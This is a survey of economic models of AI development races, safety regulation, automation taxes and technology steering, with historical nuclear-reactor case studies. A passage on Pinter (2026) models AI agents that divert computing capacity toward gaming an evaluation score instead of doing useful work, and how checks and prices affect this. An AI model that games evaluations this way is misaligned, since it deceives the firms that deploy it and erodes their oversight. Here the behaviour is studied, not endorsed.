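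The effect of subsidising a single developer depends on the size of the subsidy. If a government makes compute cheap enough for one developer, that developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, so the probability of disaster approaches zero. A small subsidy may instead push the rivals to put less effort into safety. This can happen even when the subsidised developer is more careful than its rivals, if it is only somewhat more careful. Jensen and colleagues checked that this pattern held by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, but they did not prove it.

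### Rules that backfire

Weak regulation can lower safety even without rival developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the developer's system for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer does some safety work, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

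Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company maximizes its profit by adding 0.5 units. The product's safety is then 1.0, and each company earns a profit of 0.75.

A regulator then forbids specialists to sell anything with a safety below 0.9. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule changes the maker's incentives. Previously, if the maker had done no safety work, the specialist would still have added only 0.5, and the maker would have lost revenue. Now the specialist must reach 0.9 to sell at all, so the maker can leave the work to it, and the finished product is less safe than before the rule. The maker's profit rises to 0.90, while the specialist's falls to 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market.

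A stricter rule of 1.2 for specialists alone would raise safety, but the maker could leave the specialist with almost no profit. If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the maker and 1.2 in the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84. Both do better than without regulation, because each can count on the other to do its share.

This example fixes the split of revenue, while Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over it. They found that weak rules that apply only to specialists can lower safety in a wide range of settings, if the maker would have done some safety work voluntarily and the specialist would have made a profit. The first condition matters in practice because, if customers don't pay for safety and the maker does no safety work anyway, the maker has no safety work to cut in response to a weak rule.

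Overly strict regulation can also do harm. The Anh Han and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary model, in which companies copy whatever has worked for others, to compare taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, both policies reduce risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes can lead to overregulation, where society loses innovation that would have benefited it. Jensen and colleagues add that the model leaves out competition between countries, which may regulate too little in order to get ahead of one another.

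### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared how fast competing laboratories would develop AI with how fast they would develop it under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds all of them at once. His model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at a speed of

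dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is a laboratory's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on making models more capable. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so a laboratory has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. The term φ(F) increases tenfold over the period because better AI helps with AI research.

The danger at any moment is the hazard, λ, a monthly rate of catastrophe:

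λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use, and k(F) is the danger of training a more capable one with unknown properties. S is safety knowledge, which accumulates over time. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay therefore makes each level less hazardous, because laboratories know more when they reach it, but it also means they spend more months exposed to the hazard there. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

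Each laboratory chooses its research share once. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. Otherwise, each keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving one year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

Gan measures the incentive to race by how much safety a laboratory would have to gain to accept another month of delay. If the three laboratories decided together, they would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025 in cumulative hazard, just enough to make up for receiving their money later. A laboratory deciding alone would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, with the other two bearing the rest, and because slowing down would improve its rivals' chances of winning the prize.

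| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No common rule, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

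The unlimited common rule is almost a halt. The laboratories still complete the takeoff because compute keeps doubling, and even a tiny share of it is eventually enough for a lot of research.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent probability and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He set the productivity of safety research to match another judgment in that example, that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40 per cent. He also assumed values for the growth rate of compute, the size of the prize and the discount rate, and assumed that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Most importantly, he fixed the research share at 50 per cent and then set the advantage of arriving early at whatever level would make laboratories choose that share, so the model cannot be evidence that real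 laboratories will race this fast.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule still helps, but it lowers that probability by 21 percentage points, to 3.8 per cent, instead of by 69 points. The explanation for the race is more sensitive to the inputs. In the 75 per cent case, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but only 39 per cent if laboratories already bear the full hazard of their own research. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, a 50 per cent research share is not an equilibrium, however large the advantage from arriving early.

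Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk. If they led every laboratory to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1 per cent.

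Risk compensation appears again if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 per cent improvement in productivity would cut the risk to 63 per cent if laboratories kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Gan's conclusion depends on his assumption that audits affect only safety work. An auditor who could block a model until its developer fixed it would also limit speed. But the accord sets no penalties, so his assumption seems fair here.

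Voluntary restraint by one laboratory does little to reduce the risk. If one laboratory adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan found one other arrangement that slows the laboratories to the pace of the common rule: they all publish every discovery about capabilities immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's systems, so each would take into account all the danger it added. In practice, publication comes with delays, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Like the Windfall Clause, the idea works by making winning less valuable, and it fails to the extent that companies can still keep an advantage.

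### Restraint without a regulator

Laboratories in Gan's model cannot respond to one another over time, so the threat of retaliation cannot sustain a voluntary agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their development speed at any moment and see what the other has done. Each can pause, develop at full speed or choose a speed in between, while safety research advances at a constant rate, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as safety research can handle the more capable system. Beyond that point, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits.

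A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Whether the companies race depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous a race would be for them:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown to the speed of safety research.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a joint slowdown are equilibria.
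- Above (1 − g)α, the slowdown remains an equilibrium and unconditional racing does not.

When α is 2 and β is 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 if safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. Faster safety research lowers the thresholds, which makes a slowdown easier to sustain. This result is more hopeful than that of Stafford and colleagues because companies in this model can keep pace with safety research and still advance nearly as fast as they would in a race.

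Each range suggests a different role for government. In the middle range, both companies prefer the slowdown, but neither can bring it about alone if the other races anyway. A government might only need to bring them together and help each trust that the other will slow down. In the lowest range, that would not work because the companies prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that companies would lose in a disaster, so a risk the companies would accept may be far too high for everybody else. In that case, only a binding rule would stop them.

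Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Companies often have more capable models than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered a delay before rivals can see what a company has built. A longer delay lets a company that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before the other responds. When a race would be moderately dangerous, the slowdown survives only if the delay is short enough.

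Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can respond only by cutting precautions. In the newer model companies can keep watching each other, so each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Jensen and colleagues report an intermediate result by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2022), who found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Real developers decide on speed and safety repeatedly, which is a good reason to trust the newer model more when judging laws that require disclosure.

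Rival countries might also make a deal in which the one that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and found that it can be self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it. As Jensen and colleagues describe the result, the leader has reason to offer the deal when the two countries are not too close in capability. The model draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons.

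### The number of competitors

Governments can also influence how many developers compete, through competition law, licences and public funding. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

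Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that applied to every firm would relieve the pressure to keep up.

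The critical number of firms also matters for compute policy. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical number, more resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above it, more resources increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues found that the effect of cheap compute depends on how hard it is to make capable systems safe, so a government considering limits on compute would want to know both how hard that is and how many firms are competing.

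The models differ in how much one careful developer can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down if one company credibly commits to a safer and slower path. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what the companies have at stake, and by speeding up if it is small.

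Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances. A merger that left only one developer would end the race, but it would also give that developer's owners the whole prize. The payoffs in these models don't include any harm to the public from such a concentration of power. Anyone who fears that harm as much as a catastrophe would have to add it to the models before using the results to argue for fewer developers.

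## Economic models: steering AI towards different uses and sharing the gains

In the models of racing, AI is a single technology, and developers choose how quickly and how safely to build it. Economists who study the direction of technology ask which designs or uses receive investment. For example, a hospital can buy software that reads scans in place of a radiologist, or software that lets a nurse do tests she could not do before. Both products may be safe, but the choice between them affects how much different people earn. A government might try to influence that choice, or leave it to the market and tax whoever gains.

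### Tasks and so-so automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a long list of tasks, each of which a firm can give to workers or to machines. Suppose the list is ordered by how large an advantage machines have over people, starting with the largest. Firms give machines every task up to some cut-off and hire people for the rest. Automation moves the cut-off further down the list, so machines take over tasks people used to do.

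Automation affects wages in two ways. It leaves workers with fewer tasks to compete for, which pushes pay down. It also makes production cheaper, and some of the money saved pays for work that people still do, which pushes pay up. Whichever effect is larger, labour's share of income (the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) falls in the industry that automates.

New tasks have the opposite effect. When fibre-optic cable was introduced, for example, electricians who knew how to install it were scarce. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They regard new tasks as the main reason two centuries of automation have not driven labour's share of income towards zero.

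How much workers lose overall depends on how much the machine saves. If a firm pays a worker 100 for a job and a machine can do it for 30, the firm or its customers have 70 to spend on something else. If the machine costs 98, the worker loses just as much and only 2 is left over. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second case "so-so automation". The usual example is the self-checkout till. EIG's *AI*, an essay from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, explains that customers do the cashier's work while the shop saves too little to hire anyone else. In the task model, some automation is always so-so, because the last task a firm automates is one where the machine saves it almost nothing.

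### A tax that favours software

Taxes can make a firm automate a job even when software uses more resources than a worker. Suppose a worker would do a job for 100, and the firm also pays 25 in tax. Software for the same job costs 115, plus 5.75 in tax. The firm automates because it pays 120.75 instead of 125, saving 4.25, but the government collects 19.25 less. Together, the firm and the government are 15 worse off, which is the software's extra cost before tax. With the same tax rate on both, the firm would have kept the worker.

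The rates in this example, 25 per cent for labour and 5 per cent for capital, match the averages that Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, took from a research brief by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo. The full study, *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), put the effective US tax on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The effective rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct more of the cost of equipment as it depreciates. In February 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson still relied on this study when they wrote that the tax code favours automation.

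Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax rates would be 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital, whereas at present labour is taxed more heavily than capital. They calculated that moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4.02 per cent. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 per cent of consumption, because people who take the extra jobs give up free time and machines did the tasks that return to workers nearly as cheaply.

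Acemoglu and colleagues propose a tax on automation alone if Congress will not change those rates. With a tax of 10.15 per cent, their best estimate, firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. The software in the example saves 3.4 per cent, so the firm would keep the worker. A higher tax on all capital would be less targeted, because it would also make cranes more expensive, even though firms would not replace them with workers. In their model, an automation tax with no other change raises employment by 1.14 per cent.

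The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020) disputed both the comparison of tax rates and the claim about jobs, and warned that taxing equipment more would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument about self-checkout omits the useful work cashiers can do in other jobs. That is a fair point about employment, but even if the worker in the example immediately finds an equally good job, the firm has still wasted money by spending 115 on something that could have cost 100.

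A more serious doubt is whether people would save much less when the return on saving falls. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds to tax about as much as the supply of labour does. If it responds much more strongly, a tax on capital reduces the stock of equipment, workers produce less, and they bear part of the tax through lower wages.

### Steering or redistributing

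A government that wants a different distribution of income from the one a technology produces can encourage another technology, or it can let firms choose and redistribute income afterwards. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, set out when each is better. If a government can transfer income without cost, it should pick the technology that produces the most and then share the proceeds. If it can't make transfers, the choice of technology is its only way to help poorer people, so it should accept some lost output to raise their earnings.

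Real governments are somewhere in between. Suppose one technology produces £100, of which an owner gets £80 and a worker £20, and another produces £94, of which the owner gets £60 and the worker £34. The government wants the worker to have £34, so under the first technology it has to get another £14 to the worker. If 90p of each pound it collects reaches the worker, it must take about £15.60 from the owner, who keeps £64.40, more than the £60 under the second technology. If only 50p reaches the worker, it must take £28, and the owner keeps £52. In this example, steering towards the second technology is better whenever less than 70p of each pound reaches the worker.

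Korinek and Stiglitz also derived a formula for taxing or subsidising each technology when transfers are impossible. It calculates each person's gain from the technology's effect on the pay of each kind of labour and capital, and how much of each kind that person has. It then weights each gain by how much more an extra pound is worth to that person than to the average person, and adds up the results. A technology with a positive total is subsidised, and one with a negative total is taxed.

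When labour and capital are complements, as Korinek and Stiglitz think more likely, a planner who wants higher wages should improve the capital. For example, a restaurant may want more cooks if it gets better ovens, but may need fewer if its cooks work twice as fast. Korinek and Stiglitz also found that when workers have bargaining power, firms choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even if it is somewhat less efficient.

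The 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz) adds that steering becomes more useful as technology devalues labour, but only up to a critical threshold. Past that threshold, its benefits decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. It makes little sense to protect wages by choosing worse technology once wages are a small part of what people live on.

In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek proposes steering AI towards helping workers now and using the time to build other ways of paying people. One is a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that would grow automatically with income from sources other than labour. Another is public shareholdings in AI companies.

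This matters to the dispute over whether sharing the gains from AI can wait until AI is under control. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, a country that delays building a system of transfers may need one most when workers have lost much of their economic importance and, as Kulveit and colleagues warned, much of their political influence with it.

### Taxing the people who build AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models AI as something that workers make, whereas most models of automation treat machines as capital that firms buy. It divides workers into three groups. The first does tasks that AI can also do, such as routine coding or translation. The second, which includes machine learning engineers, is needed to build AI and could also work elsewhere. The third, which includes nurses and managers, uses AI but neither builds it nor competes with it.

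As AI becomes more productive, the first group's pay falls because it has to match the price of AI. The engineers' pay rises faster than national output, while the nurses' pay rises in line with it. The ratio between the engineers' and the translators' pay depends on the productivity of AI, and the number of people in each group makes no difference. In the model's transition period, while AI is still displacing workers, the ratio is proportional to

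(productivity of AI)^(1/α),

where α is the weight of engineers in producing AI. If α is 0.5, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio.

Total output grows, so a tax on the engineers can compensate the translators and leave every group better off. The tax rate needed to keep the translators at their old standard of living rises at first, then falls because a smaller share of a much larger income is enough. The rate needed to give everyone an equal proportional gain keeps rising.

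A monopoly in AI slows these changes by charging more, so firms adopt less AI, inequality grows less and there are smaller gains to share. Early on, the monopolist's profits are too small to compensate the workers who lose, so a government that taxes only AI companies will not raise enough. Later, a tax on profits is enough. Jackson and Kanik find that the engineers would be better off after tax if the government restored competition instead, for example by capping the price of AI.

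This advice conflicts with that of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who want lower taxes on labour and an additional tax on automation. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so in their model taxing AI products does harm but taxing wages does not. The older study assumes that people work less when taxes on labour rise, which seems safer for most workers. If the tax applies only to highly paid engineers, however, the risk may be that they move abroad.

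### The pro-worker proposal

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues use the task model to develop a policy programme for government. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income |
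|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter, which lets a technician do a test that once needed a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |

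They count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. Three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics illustrate the difference. The first gives such exact instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane, so airlines stop paying for training. The second helps qualified mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also lets novices compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to repair spacecraft, which almost nobody does yet, so it threatens few existing jobs.

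Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may not buy helpful tools even when those tools would raise output. The clearest reason applies to workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on their knowledge. Suppose a team of such workers produces 100, of which the workers get 60 and the owners 40. An automated version produces only 90, but the workers get 30 and the owners 60. The owners will choose automation even though it lowers total output.

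Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The big AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups want to sell to those companies or be bought by them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science that sees building machines that are better than people at everything as the highest goal.

They suggest nine directions for policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff.
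2. Build expertise in AI within government.
3. Fund research on how people and AI can work together.
4. Award money through competitions and prizes, so that public funding doesn't protect weak ideas.
5. Tax labour and equipment more equally.
6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI firms.
7. Give workers a say in how employers use AI, including surveillance.
8. Protect people's work and expertise from uncompensated use as training data.
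9. Loosen licensing rules that stop, for example, nurses with good tools from doing some of what doctors do.

The first involves the most money. Public insurance paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 per cent of spending on schools. A government that buys on this scale influences the products, even if it doesn't intend to.

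The evidence that the market neglects pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. They write in the Brookings edition that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", but in the National Bureau of Economic Research abstract only that they "may lead to underinvestment". They also assume that AI will work better as a collaborator than alone in most expert jobs. That assumption becomes less plausible as AI agents complete more professional work unaided, and if it is wrong, Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold comes closer.

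### Can anyone identify pro-worker AI in advance?

The economist Joshua Gans wrote that the paper annoyed him. He argued that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads a capability widely tends to lower its price. Teaching everyone to read, for example, lowered the wages of people who already could. Gans doubts that anyone believes education's benefit to workers is uncertain, but the paper's classification implies this because it counts education as expertise-levelling.

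The same problem divides people who favour steering. Korinek and Stiglitz gave satellite navigation as an example of labour-friendly technology, because it lets people who barely know a city work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing apps as pro-worker, because the apps made existing drivers' knowledge worthless and those drivers' pay fell relative to the average. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on whether to count the new drivers or the existing ones, which is a political choice rather than a matter of definition.

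Gans's second objection is that nobody can predict these effects. Even an AI teaching assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues present as pro-worker might let less skilled people teach, which would make it expertise-levelling. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), adds that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers to other work. It argues that planners in Washington know less than the firms that use a technology. EIG points out that planners would also have to foresee which later inventions a so-so technology might make possible. It fears that the largest AI companies would end up writing the rules, because they have the technical knowledge regulators lack. EIG would rather help displaced workers, which is useful however AI develops.

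Acemoglu and colleagues largely concede that it is hard to predict how employers will use a technology. They describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and an Amazon app that monitors delivery drivers, and guess that the two use much the same technology. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for monitoring too. Rules on surveillance, or a works council that can object later, would catch such a change, which a label attached to the product at the time of purchase would miss.

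Some of the other nine directions need no forecast either. A government can tax workers and software equally without knowing which software is good for workers, and it can block a merger on ordinary grounds. Gans is more persuasive about grants and purchases, where an official has to choose a project. But schools and hospitals are going to buy AI anyway, so asking how it will affect their staff seems better than not asking, as long as nobody relies heavily on the answer.

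The proposal identifies two specific market distortions, the tax gap and the incentive to replace well-paid workers even when this reduces output. Gans and AEI therefore go too far when they say it doesn't identify what the market gets wrong, in the way economists did for pollution. A fairer complaint is that few of the nine directions follow from either distortion. Loosening licences, for instance, encourages the expertise-levelling that the paper calls ambiguous. AEI's assurance that higher productivity will eventually raise wages is also uncertain, because in the task model it depends on whether new tasks appear.

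### Learning before adopting

One response to a technology with unpredictable effects is to introduce it slowly and watch what happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that may prove harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, but a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back.

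A small example shows why that matters. A technology would earn a sector 10 a year for two years, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, a sector that can't give it up loses 60 in the second year instead of earning 10. Everyone learns whether it is dangerous at the end of the first year. Adopting at once has an 80 per cent chance of earning 20 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50, which gives an average gain of 6. Waiting a year earns 10 if the technology is safe and nothing if it is dangerous, an average of 8. Adopting at once is therefore better than never adopting, but waiting is better still. If the sector could abandon the technology without loss after a year, adopting at once would earn 18 on average.

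In the full model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because it would do more damage if it went wrong. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt too quickly. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy may combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

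The argument for waiting assumes that people learn while they wait. Gans (2024) replies that regulators may discover harms mainly by seeing AI in use, in which case delay postpones the knowledge along with the benefits. His case for faster adoption is stronger when users can reverse it, so the two models are partly compatible. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic program within a week, and a trial there would help regulators learn about its harms. The argument for waiting applies to irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

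In another paper, on the direction of innovation, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance, because courts can use information that regulators didn't have. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets are worth, and a worker whose skill has lost its market value usually has nobody to sue.

### Misaligned agents and market prices

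Economic policy may also affect how much misaligned AI systems do what they shouldn't. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a score that the owner doesn't care about, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. It diverts an amount b of its capacity to the score until

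m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Here ψ and b₀ describe how attractive the score is. The term m is the share of profits that firms expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all of them. More diversion makes that disaster more likely.

Suppose ψ is 10, b₀ is 1, there is no risk of disaster, and another unit of useful work earns 2. The agent then diverts 4 units. When agents across the economy divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If another unit of useful work now earns 2.5, each agent diverts only 3 units. Pinter calls this price discipline. But if diversion has also created a 40 per cent chance of losing half of all output, firms expect to keep only 80 per cent of their profits, so the expected return on useful work falls back to 2. The disaster doesn't affect the agent's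 score, so each agent diverts 4 units again. For some values, the model has two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence because AI systems were estimating how far AI systems deviate from what people intend.

A simple tax on computing would not always help. In an economy with one industry, companies can install too much AI capacity because none of them accounts for the risk it adds for the others, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. With two industries, more AI can be beneficial. Adding it in the device industry can raise the price of software, which gives the agents in software firms a reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, the same charge on AI capacity helps in one industry but does harm in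 the other.

Paying for more checks on AI agents doesn't always help either. When every firm checks more, useful work increases, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, so some of the diversion returns. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from new capacity to checking can avoid this problem, reducing diversion and the risk of disaster without any loss of useful production.

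## Historical case studies: how public bodies selected earlier technologies

Economic models can show when a government should steer a technology, but not whether governments have succeeded in doing so. Historians have studied several attempts. After the Second World War, the US Navy, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency each spent heavily on particular approaches to a technical problem. They were buying for their own purposes, and civilians later used the resulting technologies.

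### A submarine engine becomes a power station

A nuclear reactor usually needs a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant, which carries away the heat. Soft Machines' blog history *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that engineers can combine them in many ways. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada's reactors use heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons. Britain's first power reactors used graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide as the coolant.

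Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, needed an engine that would fit in a submarine. According to Touran's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020), engineers at the government laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, suggested water. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the core could be compact, and water systems were already familiar at sea. Rickover at first preferred liquid sodium, and he had both kinds of reactor built. The water-cooled *Nautilus* sailed in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* leaked, and the Navy eventually gave it a water reactor too.

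The government wanted a civilian plant quickly, so it adapted a cancelled aircraft-carrier reactor for the Shippingport power station, which opened in 1957. Shippingport cost about ten times as much to build as an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. The 1954 five-year plan of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, covered five reactor designs. Only two were light-water reactors, but those two could draw on the Navy's work.

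The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that this head start decided the market. Lock-in means an early design persists because investment, skills and rules have grown up around it. Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100 and the first of design B costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts a design's cost by a tenth. If a navy pays for eight plants of design A, the eighth costs 73. A utility comparing 73 with 90 will order A, although the eighth plant of design B would have cost only 66. Uncertainty makes this worse, because buyers learn only about the design they try.

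Private companies then added to the Navy's head start. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money, and Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*. But the offers worked, and US utilities bought four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that the actual costs of building and running the earliest commercial plants became known only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that now exist.

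Light water reactors dominated the world market by the end of 1975, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. The American manufacturers had won their market, but many of their customers did badly. *History of Technology Policy* reports that US utilities cancelled 102 of the 218 nuclear plants they ordered, which cost shareholders and ratepayers about $74 billion. Utilities had many reasons to cancel, so another design might have fared no better.

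### The safety problem that came with the design

The great weakness of light-water reactors is that if the cooling water escapes, the fuel's radioactivity can produce enough heat to melt it even after operators stop the chain reaction. Engineers had long known this, but they were confident that in small plants the containment building around the reactor would hold the radioactivity even if the core melted.

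Utilities then ordered much larger nuclear plants. Designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts in the late 1960s, when engineers had experience operating plants of only up to about 200 megawatts. A bigger core gives off more heat after shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment in proportion. In October 1967, a task force told the AEC that a melted core could break through the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling equipment that engineers had hardly tested.

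In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model of a reactor core, let its water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the same break as the original water. The experiment showed that the methods used to predict such accidents were unreliable. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and its pipes were arranged differently.

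The AEC was badly placed to respond. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it had moved money from light-water safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while their caseload grew by about 600 per cent. It tried to keep the Idaho results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power.

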